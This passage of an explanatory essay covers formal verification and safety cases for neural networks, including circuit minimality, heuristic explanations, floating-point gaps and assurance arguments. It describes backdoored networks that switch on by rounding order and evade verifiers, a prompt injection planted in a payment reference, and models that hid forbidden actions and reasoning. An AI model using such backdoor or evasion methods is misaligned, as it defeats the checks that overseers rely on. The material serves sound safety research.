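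When a circuit's scores are close to a network's, people can use a result about the circuit to prove one about the network, though agreement alone doesn't make either of them safe. Suppose someone proves that a circuit's score for "stop sign" is at least 1 higher than any other score throughout a region of inputs. If each of the network's scores is within 0.3 of the circuit's in that region, then the network's score for "stop sign" is at least 0.4 higher than any other. The result applies only inside the region, so a photograph of a different stop sign would need its own proof. The auditor also has to trust the verifier, unless the verifier produces a proof that a smaller program can check.

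### Four meanings of "smallest circuit"

People find small circuits easier to understand, so researchers try to remove every part that isn't needed. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards for having done so. Their example is a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1. It combines six parts by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The parts compute:

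- part 1: *y*
- parts 2 and 3: *x*
- parts 4 and 5: *x* XOR *y*
- part 6: always 0

Parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network's output is *y*. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs *y* for every input.

| Standard | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some single part breaks it | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
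| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

The locally minimal circuit is larger than necessary, because parts 2 and 3 can be removed together even though removing only one of them changes the output. This cannot happen if adding parts to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful, so in that case every locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal.

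Stricter standards of minimality require more checks, each of which may be a slow query to the verifier. For a network with 1,000 parts, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes roughly ten checks, while finding a locally minimal one can take up to a million. Hadad and colleagues reduce the work for the stricter standards by also searching for small groups of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one.

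The example also shows that a network can have several good circuits for the same behaviour. Part 1 alone computes *y*, and so do parts 2 and 4 together, which share no parts with the first circuit. A company could therefore certify a circuit correctly and still be wrong to present it as the only mechanism behind the behaviour. If a later update changed the other circuit, the company's engineers might not realise that the change mattered.

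In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no established way to find a unique or provably correct circuit in a real-world transformer. They test their circuit-finding method on artificial transformers trained to carry out a known program, so that the right circuit is known in advance. A safety case should therefore claim only that a circuit agrees with the network within a stated region and tolerance.

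### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K work, doubts that proof is the right goal for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which appeared alongside the compact-proofs paper, calls provable guarantees for such networks unworkable in the long term, mainly because of structureless noise. A proof has to allow for every way a network's parts might interact, and it is very hard to prove that no pattern exists. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no known reason to expect anything else.

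ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead. A heuristic explanation assumes there is no pattern except where someone has pointed one out, and gives a best estimate on that basis. For π, the estimate is that one in ten digits is zero. For the 10,000 leftovers in the earlier example, the estimate is a total effect of around 0.1, not 10. If someone later finds a pattern, the estimate changes, whereas the conclusion of a correct proof can't.

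To test this, Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the Max-of-K network. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. Its estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

ARC also proposes surprise accounting, a way to measure how much an explanation explains. You add the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning the number of things that had to turn out right for no apparent reason, to the surprise that remains once you accept the explanation. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of guessing a coin toss correctly.

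ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs "true". There are 2⁸ = 256 possible input combinations, so with no explanation the surprise is 256 bits, one for each combination. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs. This takes 1 bit to state and leaves 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits of surprise, for a total of about 107. A full explanation is that the lower half of the circuit is the opposite of the upper half, so the output is "A or not A", which is always true. This explanation is also a proof, and it takes 23 bits to state and leaves no surprise.

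ARC hopes to have computers search for explanations with low total surprise while a network is being trained. If this works for large models, it could help estimate the probability of failures that are too rare to show up in tests. The estimates would still depend on the explanation including every important pattern. This is a serious weakness against an attacker, who could plant a hidden trigger of the kind that the default assumption ignores. ARC wants to follow the training process partly so that the explanation can account for such triggers.

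No checker can accept or reject a heuristic explanation as it can a proof. A reviewer can repeat the calculation but still has to judge whether the search for patterns was thorough enough. In its safety case, the bank could use such an estimate, like its test report, as evidence about how likely a leak is, but it couldn't call the estimate a certificate.

### The size of the networks

These methods have so far worked on networks far smaller than a commercial language model. The Max-of-K networks with the largest vocabulary handled 128 different numbers and have fewer than 13,000 weights, assuming their internal width was the same as in the main experiment. ARC's estimate is for the same kind of network. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, about 20 million times as many as a standard Max-of-4 network. Hadad and colleagues found circuits in larger and more practical networks, but those networks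 classify images, and the guarantees cover only small regions around chosen inputs.

Some proposals for provably safe AI would need proofs about much larger models. Gross and colleagues think getting such proofs depends largely on whether interpretability can scale, and opinions on that differ. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) is unusually hopeful. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had long accepted the common view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. For example, one neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now attributes most of this to ordinary flaws in early networks and in the tools for studying them, and believes that researchers can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

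Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could study a network's neurons directly, without first training a second model to untangle them, which would remove one source of error from an interpretability proof. But knowing a neuron's main function doesn't tell you what it does in every case. A neuron that nearly always responds to cars may respond weakly to many other things, and a proof would have to bound the combined effect of those weak responses, so the problem of structureless noise would remain.

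Two leading industrial teams have shifted their focus away from fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), dated 3 December, reports that Anthropic's team has moved substantially over the past year towards research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and seven colleagues, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems.

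Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their text may miss signs of trouble. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. A tool that reveals hidden reasoning most of the time can help with both problems, but it can't support a theorem about every input.

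Lindsey's update means that fewer people at Anthropic are working towards the complete explanations that proofs about large models would depend on, though it doesn't show that such proofs are impossible. The bank should therefore plan its safety case without a proof about the assistant's internals. It could ask the model's developer for evidence from internal monitoring, with measured rates of missed leaks and false alarms, and add this to its own tests. If the bank wants a proof about a neural network now, it should choose a small network with few inputs and a precise safety limit, like the controller for the heated tank.

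## Testing whether the theorem covers the deployed AI system

Suppose an engineer has proved that the neural network controlling the tank's heater never lets the tank get more than 30 degrees warmer than the room. The safety case needs a claim about the real tank, whose network runs on a particular chip and gets its temperature readings from a particular sensor. Five gaps can separate the theorem from that claim, and most are wider for a language model like the bank's assistant.

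| Gap | What the theorem is about | What the safety claim is about |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One set of weights | The weights the product uses today |
| Arithmetic | Exact numbers | Numbers that the hardware rounds |
| Inputs | A stated region or distribution | Whatever users and attackers send |
| Property | Accuracy, or agreement with a circuit | Harm |
| Surroundings | One run of the network | A product with tools, memory, other models and people |

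### The weights in the proof and the weights in use

Developers often compress a network before releasing it, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits, and they may retrain it later. Either change produces a different network, which the old theorem doesn't cover. At 30 degrees, the tank's controller may add at most 3 degrees. If compression raised its output there from 2.98 to 3.05, the tank would warm to 30.05 degrees and leave the proved range. An ordinary test would probably miss such a small change.

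An auditor can compare cryptographic hashes to check whether the deployed weights are the ones the theorem covers. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The auditor should take the hash of the deployed weights from the machine that runs the product, because the copy in the company's archive may not be the one in use. The auditor should also check the software that prepares the network's inputs in the same way.

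If the hashes differ, someone has to repeat the proof for the new weights. For a Max-of-K network, this only requires rerunning the numerical part. Checking that the proof covers the deployed model is harder when the bank rents the model from another company and can't see the weights. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann treats this as an open problem, because people who receive a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to their system. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish a fact without revealing the data behind it, may help, but Ammann expects adapting them to take more work.

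### Exact numbers and rounded numbers

Most neural networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, although the exact answer is 1. The 64-bit format gives 1, and so does the 32-bit format if the computer subtracts first. Chips that add many numbers in parallel may use a different order each time.

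Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate a verifier's results. Starting from an ordinary trained network, they searched for inputs that disproved a verifier's robustness results. They also built networks for which a second type of verifier gave wrong results.

Some verifiers do allow for rounding, but only to calculate reliable limits on what the network would output in exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this is the wrong target because the deployed network doesn't use exact arithmetic. They took a handwritten-digit classifier that earlier researchers had trained to be robust and added a hidden detector. The detector adds constants like the ones above, and the sum depends on the precision or order of the additions. When the sum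 indicates a chosen environment, a backdoor makes the network give wrong answers.

Two versions of the network detected numerical precision. Each classified 98.11 percent of the test images correctly in one number format and 0.11 percent in the other. Three more versions detected the order of additions. The table shows the accuracy of the one easiest to trigger, with two software libraries and two types of processor.

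| Environment | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |

The weights and images were the same throughout. In three of the four rows, changing how many images the computer processed together switched the backdoor on or off.

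Szász and colleagues then ran eight leading verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images. A verifier that accounted for every way of running the backdoored networks would have certified none of the images as robust. All ten configurations caught the easiest order backdoor, four caught the second, and none caught the hardest one or the precision backdoor. One of the verifiers, β-CROWN, is closely related to the one that Hadad and colleagues used to check circuits, so the auditor should ask the same question about guarantees for circuits.

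Because the backdoors were planted, the experiment can't show how often an honestly built network would fail. The result matters most when the supplier may be hostile. But honestly built networks can fail too. Jia and Rinard's search worked on an ordinary network, and Szász and colleagues cite other work from 2025 in which reordering the additions was enough to produce adversarial inputs.

Giving the verifier more digits doesn't help, because the product still rounds. One remedy is to make the product add its numbers in a fixed order and have the verifier use the same order, precision and rounding rules. Szász and colleagues prove that a standard verification method is then reliable for simple sums. If the order can vary, checking a single order isn't enough in general, and they suspect that finding the worst order is computationally intractable. Another remedy is fixed-point arithmetic,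 which stores numbers as multiples of a fixed step and so keeps rounding errors within known limits.

For a small network, the engineer can also leave a margin for rounding error. If the tank's controller provably adds at most 2.9 degrees at the boundary in exact arithmetic, and a separate argument shows that rounding in any order changes its output by at most 0.1, the tank stays within its limit.

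The auditor can check for arithmetic problems by running the same inputs on the product's hardware, in batches of different sizes, and comparing the outputs with a high-precision calculation. A large difference means the theorem may not apply. Agreement is weaker evidence that it does, since one backdoor stayed hidden in all eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried.

### Inputs that the theorem leaves out

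A theorem that guarantees 95 percent accuracy for a Max-of-4 network still allows as many as 838,860 wrong answers, and an attacker can search for the inputs that produce them. A theorem about a region of inputs covers hostile inputs only within that region. For example, a small region around one photograph of a stop sign does not include a photograph of the same sign in the rain.

Suitable regions are even harder to define for text. Adding "not" to a customer's instruction is a small change to the text but reverses its meaning.

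The auditor can take a log of real inputs, add the attacks that testers have tried, and count how many meet the theorem's conditions. The count needs repeating because people change their behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of human drivers, who might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. A safety record from before that change might no longer apply.

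A guard can solve this by checking each input and switching to a safe fallback when the input is outside the region. The tank's guard could turn off the heater whenever the sensor reads above 30. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose similar monitors that check whether the proof's assumptions still hold and, if not, hand control to a backup system with a smaller set of safety rules. A guard is practical only if the region covers most normal use. If the bank's assistant declined every question outside a small proved region, it would decline almost everything.

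### Accuracy and harm

Most proofs about neural networks concern accuracy, robustness or agreement with a circuit, but a safety case is about harm. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm, but none is generally accepted. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world, so a formal definition would need a very detailed model of the world. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but a network's beliefs are hard to extract. People also disagree about what counts as harmful in borderline cases.

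A developer can replace harm with something easier to check. The bank might forbid any reply that contains another customer's account number, but the assistant could still reveal that customer's salary or spell out the number in words. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people or machines aim for it. The rule has to be more precise when the system is better at finding ways to satisfy it.

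To test for this gap, the bank can list past incidents and other plausible harms, then check which ones the theorem rules out. If the list has 40 entries and the theorem rules out three, the safety case should cite the theorem only for those three.

Sometimes it helps to define safety for the whole system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can specify safety for a car as a whole, for example that it doesn't collide with anything, even though they can't formally specify what it means for the car's software to recognise objects correctly. Similarly, the bank can't define good advice, but it can define a payment that the customer didn't order.

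### Tools, memory, other models and people

A theorem about a network usually covers one run, from an input to an output. The bank's assistant runs repeatedly as it looks up an account, reads the result, saves a note and writes a message, and each output can affect the next input. A fraudster could therefore put instructions in the reference line of a small payment and wait for the assistant to read them. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds remarks that a trivial loop is enough to turn a tool into an agent. The loop repeatedly gets the best next action from the tool and carries it out automatically.

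The auditor can diagram every channel into and out of the model and note which assumption of the theorem covers each one. The auditor can then change one part at a time to see how much the guarantee depends on it. For example, the assistant might get a new tool, its memory might fill with hostile text, or another model might start sending it nonsense.

One remedy is to give each component a contract stating what it may assume about incoming messages and what it must guarantee about outgoing ones. Engineers can then prove each component correct separately and check that the contracts fit together. Many AI components have no specification to build a contract from, so Dalrymple and colleagues point to techniques for inferring contracts automatically. If nothing is known about a component, the components that receive its messages must handle anything it sends. The bank's gateway does this by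 rejecting payment orders regardless of how the assistant came to write them, provided the isolation around it holds. On seL4, that isolation depends on the assumptions behind the kernel's proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in a similar way. The model includes a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the proof has to hold for all of them, so nobody has to predict what a customer will do. But if the set includes customers who willingly send their savings to a fraudster, no proof can guarantee that customers will keep their money.

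### Proposals to prove safety in the physical world

Some researchers want to close these gaps with much larger proofs. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, should provably satisfy requirements that people set. They argue that this is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled AGI, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Even an AI system that nobody understands could be required to supply a safety proof with every action it recommends, much as in proof-carrying code.

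The proposal depends on precise formal models of physical, digital and even social systems. It also covers hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in memory chips. Sensors, memory and processors would each come with a proof based on physics and reveal any tampering. Engineers would then combine these parts into larger systems, with proofs at every level.

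For the network itself, Tegmark describes a different approach in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A program analyzed a network that had learned to add and wrote Python code for the same algorithm. The researchers then translated the code into Dafny, a language for verified programs, and proved that it adds any numbers correctly. This avoids most of the difficulty of reasoning about weights, but the theorem is about the extracted code, so the company has to use that code in place of the network or prove that the two always agree. Tegmark acknowledges that the example is a toy.

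Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, present a broader family of methods called guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

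In the tank example, the world model is the equation for the tank's temperature, and the specification is that the tank never gets more than 35 degrees warmer than the room. The verifier is the program that checks the proposed boundary of 30. Without the equation, the verifier could prove only how much heat the network adds, not how hot the tank gets.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, followed by models that provably agree with the laws of physics. The highest level uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The theorem about the bank's gateway comes close to this level because it holds whatever the assistant writes and whatever happens outside the bank, though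 it assumes working hardware.

### The state of Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple directed it at first. Its original thesis, from early 2024, was that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and that success would build consensus for deploying powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify its work.

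The programme has since changed considerably. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says ARIA stopped an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning because general-purpose models were likely to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs, and cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

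By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. On the funding page for *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asks teams to state their threat models and assumptions, and a separate team attacks each verified system. Some of the more ambitious theoretical work continues, including an Oxford project that ARIA's *Funded projects* describes as certifying AI agents "in the world". The programme ends in late 2027.

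ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the wide availability of powerful models. Neither reason depends on a proof about a power grid or a clinical trial having failed, so the change of direction doesn't show that such proofs are impossible. But it makes the programme less likely to provide the example sceptics want to see, a guarantee about a complicated physical system in everyday use.

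### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks some of its advocates claim far too much. Even a small language model has billions of weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. A world model doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time this takes on directly studying what could go wrong and why.

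The main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the best current theories appear to be completely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. This is a good answer to Goertzel, but it doesn't help with the DNA machine. As Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can determine from physics alone whether a molecule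 is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

They have three replies to the general complaint that the world is too complicated to model. One is to include uncertainty in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds with probability at least (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. For the tank, a one-in-a-million chance of error per minute would reduce the guarantee to about 59 percent over a year. Someone also has to estimate *ε*, probably from tests and experience, so the proof can't be much more convincing than that estimate.

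They also argue that an AI system could pose a serious danger to humanity only if it could plan reliably in the real world, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less persuasive because an attacker needs to predict only one route to harm, while a safety proof has to cover all of them. People might also be unable to audit an AI system's own model of the world.

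Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage when people can test the assumptions. An engineer can measure how fast the tank cools and compare the result with the equation, but nobody can run a comparable test on a model of everything a chatbot's advice might lead to.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to concerns about specifying harm by arguing that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. This should make omissions easier to find, but people would still have to decide which outcomes count as harm.

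### Guarantees that hold up

AI systems can now write very large proofs, such as the 6.5 million lines about Signal's software, so the effort of writing proofs is a weaker objection for ordinary programs than it used to be. But better provers can't supply a missing definition of harm or show that a model of the human body is accurate. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs get larger, and wants people to focus their checking there.

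The choice of claim affects both whether a proof about a DNA synthesiser is feasible and how much it covers. Dalrymple and colleagues count a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens among the easier near-term goals. Its specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, and the proof would cover the software that compares each order with the list, along with tamper-resistant hardware. Proving that everything the machine makes is safe for humans would require a model of human biology that doesn't exist. The narrower guarantee is achievable, but the machine could still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

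Guarantees about neural networks vary in the same way. The tank's controller has one input, a measurable limit and an equation that engineers can test. So once they have dealt with the weights, the rounding and the sensor, a proof can support a claim about the real tank. Nobody could prove that the bank's assistant never harms a customer, even if its network were small enough to analyse, because nobody can state that claim as a theorem. The bank can still aim to guarantee that no message from the assistant can start a payment, which doesn't require a theorem about the assistant's network.

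## Placing the certificate in the safety argument and weighing it

The bank's assistant is not allowed to make payments, but some customers will ask it to. Suppose the bank adds a filter, a small neural network that reads each message first and sends anyone who asks for a payment to the ordinary payment page. If the filter misses a payment request, the assistant may try to act on it, and only the gateway can then stop the payment.

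The supplier has proved that the filter misses at most 2 percent of the payment requests in a stated distribution. This distribution is a list of message templates, such as "Please send [amount] to [name]", with a probability for each wording. In the bank's logs, 95 percent of real payment requests follow the distribution. The bank's safety team estimates a 1 percent chance that the proof doesn't apply to the running filter at all. These figures are invented, but any safety case that includes a proof has to combine similar ones.

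### An argument around the proof

A safety case is weak if it cites the proof directly under the claim that the filter works, with no argument connecting the two. Denney and Pai, in *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, object that most safety cases treat the output of formal tools as a black box in this way. A reader then can't tell why the tool deserves trust or whether its result suits the claim. In their pattern, the safety case restates the informal claim in formal language, breaks the formal claim into smaller ones, and supports each with a proof or an inspection.

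The top claim for the filter could be that it has at most an 8 percent chance of missing the next payment request. The table shows the sub-claims that this claim needs and how much each row adds to the 8 percent. The first four rows divide up the 1 percent chance that the proof doesn't apply.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Adds to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| The formal theorem means what the bank thinks it means | Clause-by-clause review, and a deliberately broken filter for which the proof fails | 0.5% |
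| The theorem's assumptions hold | Tests of the text processing and the arithmetic | 0.2% |
| The bank runs the filter that the theorem is about | A hash from the live machine | 0.2% |
| The proof is valid | The certificate, accepted by several checkers | 0.1% |
| At least 95 percent of real payment requests follow the stated distribution | A sample from the logs | 5% |
| On that distribution, the filter misses at most 2 percent | Follows from the first four rows | 2% |

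The certificate is direct evidence only for the fourth row. Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and assessing safety cases, makes a similar separation. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat a proof as a calculation that engineers do outside the argument. The argument itself contains just a plain claim, such as "source code *x* satisfies specification *y*", a reference to the proof as evidence, and further claims about why the tools deserve trust. Engineers can reuse these claims for the next proof.

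Assurance 2.0 also distinguishes a claim about something measured from a claim about something useful. For the filter, the measured claim is that several checkers accepted a particular file, and the useful claim is that the filter misses at most 2 percent of requests from the templates. Inferring the useful claim from the measured one requires a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the inference holds. Here, the side-claim would be that the wording, the assumptions and the deployed filter are all as they should be.

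Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, so that the parent claim must be true if its sub-claims and side-claim are. They argue that if the sub-claims only "strongly suggest" the parent, the step is either wrong or incomplete. Without the row about real requests, the filter's argument would be incomplete, because every other row could be true while most customers wrote messages unlike any of the templates.

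### Showing what the proof relies on

Denney and Pai tried their pattern on the Swift, an unmanned aircraft. The informal claim was that during descent the autopilot correctly computes the setting of the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft. They restated this claim for AutoCert, a tool that breaks a requirement on source code into logical conditions and passes them to theorem provers. Their software then turned AutoCert's output into part of an argument and attached it to the autopilot's safety case. A reader can trace the claim down to the individual proofs and see where the tool could not proceed and a person has to inspect the code.

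A related method turns the proof itself into an argument. Basir, Fischer and Denney, in *Deriving Safety Cases from Machine-Generated Proofs*, applied it to part of an attitude control system. The resulting argument separates the assumptions the proof used from those that were available but unused. The proof assumed, for example, that a certain variable holds an angular velocity. A safety engineer had written this assumption down separately, so someone needed to check it against the code.

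Basir and colleagues found that converting a proof directly into a safety argument gives far too much detail, so they group routine steps to make the argument readable. For a proof of several million lines, the list of assumptions it uses is probably the most valuable part of the method. In *Deriving Safety Cases for the Formal Safety Certification of Automatically Generated Code*, Basir, Denney and Fischer similarly aim to expose the assumptions and outside dependencies behind a proof. For the rest of the software argument, engineers can combine patterns from Hawkins and Kelly's *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*.

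### Recording doubts

People who have spent months on a safety case tend to look for reasons to believe it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) worry about this confirmation bias in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*. In Assurance 2.0, developers are meant to counter it by recording defeaters, specific reasons why part of the argument might be wrong.

A reviewer of the filter might write: "The templates come from typed messages, but customers can now dictate." The reviewer attaches this defeater to the sub-claim about real requests, and from then on nobody may count the argument as valid until someone has investigated. There are three possible outcomes:

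- The logs show that dictated requests do fit the templates. The bank records this as a refutation and keeps it for future reviewers who have the same worry.
- They don't fit, and the difference matters. The bank has to change the filter or the argument.
- They don't fit, but there are so few that the bank accepts the problem as a residual doubt.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow a residual doubt only if it wouldn't change the decision. That depends on how high a chance of a miss the bank can tolerate. A 1 percent doubt about the proof would make no difference if the bank could accept a 10 percent chance of a miss, but it would be enough to reject the argument if the bank needed that chance to be at most 0.5 percent.

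### Why the terms add

The filter can miss a payment request in only three situations:

- The proof doesn't apply, which has a probability of 1 percent.
- The request falls outside the stated distribution, which has a probability of 5 percent.
- The proof applies and the request follows the distribution, but it is one of the requests that the theorem allows the filter to miss. This has a probability of at most 2 percent.

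The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, however they are related. So:

probability of a miss ≤ 1% + 5% + 2% = 8%

If the supplier takes a year to cut the proved error from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, the bound drops only to 6.1 percent. Even a proof that the filter never misses a request from the templates would leave the bound at 6 percent.

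Other kinds of proof could help more. A theorem about a wider set of templates would reduce the 5 percent, and a proof that covers rounding would remove part of the 1 percent. But no proof can establish how customers write, or whether the formal theorem expresses what the bank wants.

The 8 percent combines two frequencies, the 5 percent and the 2 percent, with the safety team's 1 percent degree of belief that the proof doesn't apply, so it isn't a forecast that the filter will miss eight requests in every hundred. The team is 99 percent sure that the filter misses at most about 7 percent of requests in the long run, but if the proof doesn't apply, the filter might miss nearly all of them. A safety case should therefore give the 7 percent and the 1 percent separately, as well as the total. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) suggested a similar division in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0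 Arguments*, with frequencies inside the claims and the assessor's uncertainty outside them.

Adding is right when every sub-claim has to hold, but Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend it for every step. In a large argument the doubts pile up until the top claim looks hopeless, whatever the quality of the evidence. They now choose a rule according to why the argument has several sub-claims:

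| Why there are several sub-claims | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All of them have to hold | Add the doubts | Doubts of 5% and 10% give at most 15% |
| They support the same claim in independent ways | Multiply the doubts | Doubts of 5% and 10% give 0.5% |
| They cover separate situations | Average, weighted by how much each situation matters | Doubts of 2% in 95% of cases and 100% in the rest give 6.9% |

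The last example is the filter, on the assumptions that the proof applies and that the filter misses every request outside the templates.

Software that combines evidence automatically also needs a sound rule for doing so. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes storing each proof or test result as a machine-readable record, tied by a hash to the model or data it describes. Software then combines the records according to rules as developers assemble a system, and a prototype blocks releases that break a safety policy. In one example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, and Zhao suggests the lower score as a conservative value for the pair. But the models may fail on different inputs, so if the pair is right only when both models are, its score could be as low as 0.4.

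### What testing alone supports

Suppose testers pick *n* real payment requests at random and the filter catches them all. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, which falls to 5 percent when *p* × *n* is about 3. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below 3/*n*.

By this rule, 150 clean trials support a miss rate of at most 2 percent, and 38 support a rate of at most 8 percent. These trials cover all real requests, including those outside the templates, and require no proof. If the filter misses 1 or 2 percent, the testers will probably see a few misses and need more trials, but testing would still take far less work than a proof. At error rates this high, a proof adds little to the case for ordinary use.

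The two kinds of evidence work better together. The 8 percent bound assumes that the filter misses every request outside the templates. If testers try 300 randomly chosen real requests from outside the templates and the filter catches them all, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses at most 1 percent of such requests. The 5 percent term then shrinks to about 0.3 percent, most of which allows for the chance that the true miss rate is higher, and the total falls to about 3.3 percent. A few days of testing would therefore lower the total more than a twentyfold improvement in the theorem would. But testing on a random sample doesn't show how well the filter would hold up against a fraudster who searches for wordings it misses.

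Testing becomes impractical when failures must be very rare. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, puts the practical limit at a failure probability of about one in 10,000, which takes 30,000 failure-free trials to show by the 3/*n* rule. The worst failures in a passenger aircraft must occur less than about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing one system would take around 115,000 years.

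Certifiers can approve aircraft software because they don't rely on testing alone. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if you know nothing else about a system, *n* hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another *n* failure-free hours. But if you were already 95 percent sure that the software had no critical faults, the same test would justify expecting about ten times as many further hours without a critical failure. A proof can help supply that earlier confidence.

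### The probability of perfection

The mathematician Bev Littlewood suggested connecting proofs with failure rates by asking how likely a piece of software is to be perfect. Perfect software will never fail in a way that matters, however long people use it. A program with a valid proof can still be imperfect, because its specification may be wrong. An assessor therefore has to decide how strong the proof is as evidence of perfection.

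Perfect software never fails, so the probability that a single program fails on any occasion can't be higher than the probability that it is imperfect. If the bank is 99 percent sure that its gateway is perfect, the gateway's chance of wrongly passing the next payment order is at most 1 percent.

The idea is more powerful for a system with two channels, either of which can keep it safe. Littlewood had worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down its reactor. The main one ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to believe it was free of faults. The backup was simple enough that someone might believe it had none.

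It would be wrong to multiply the failure rates of two ordinary channels. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues note in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* that nobody can assume the channels fail independently. A situation that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

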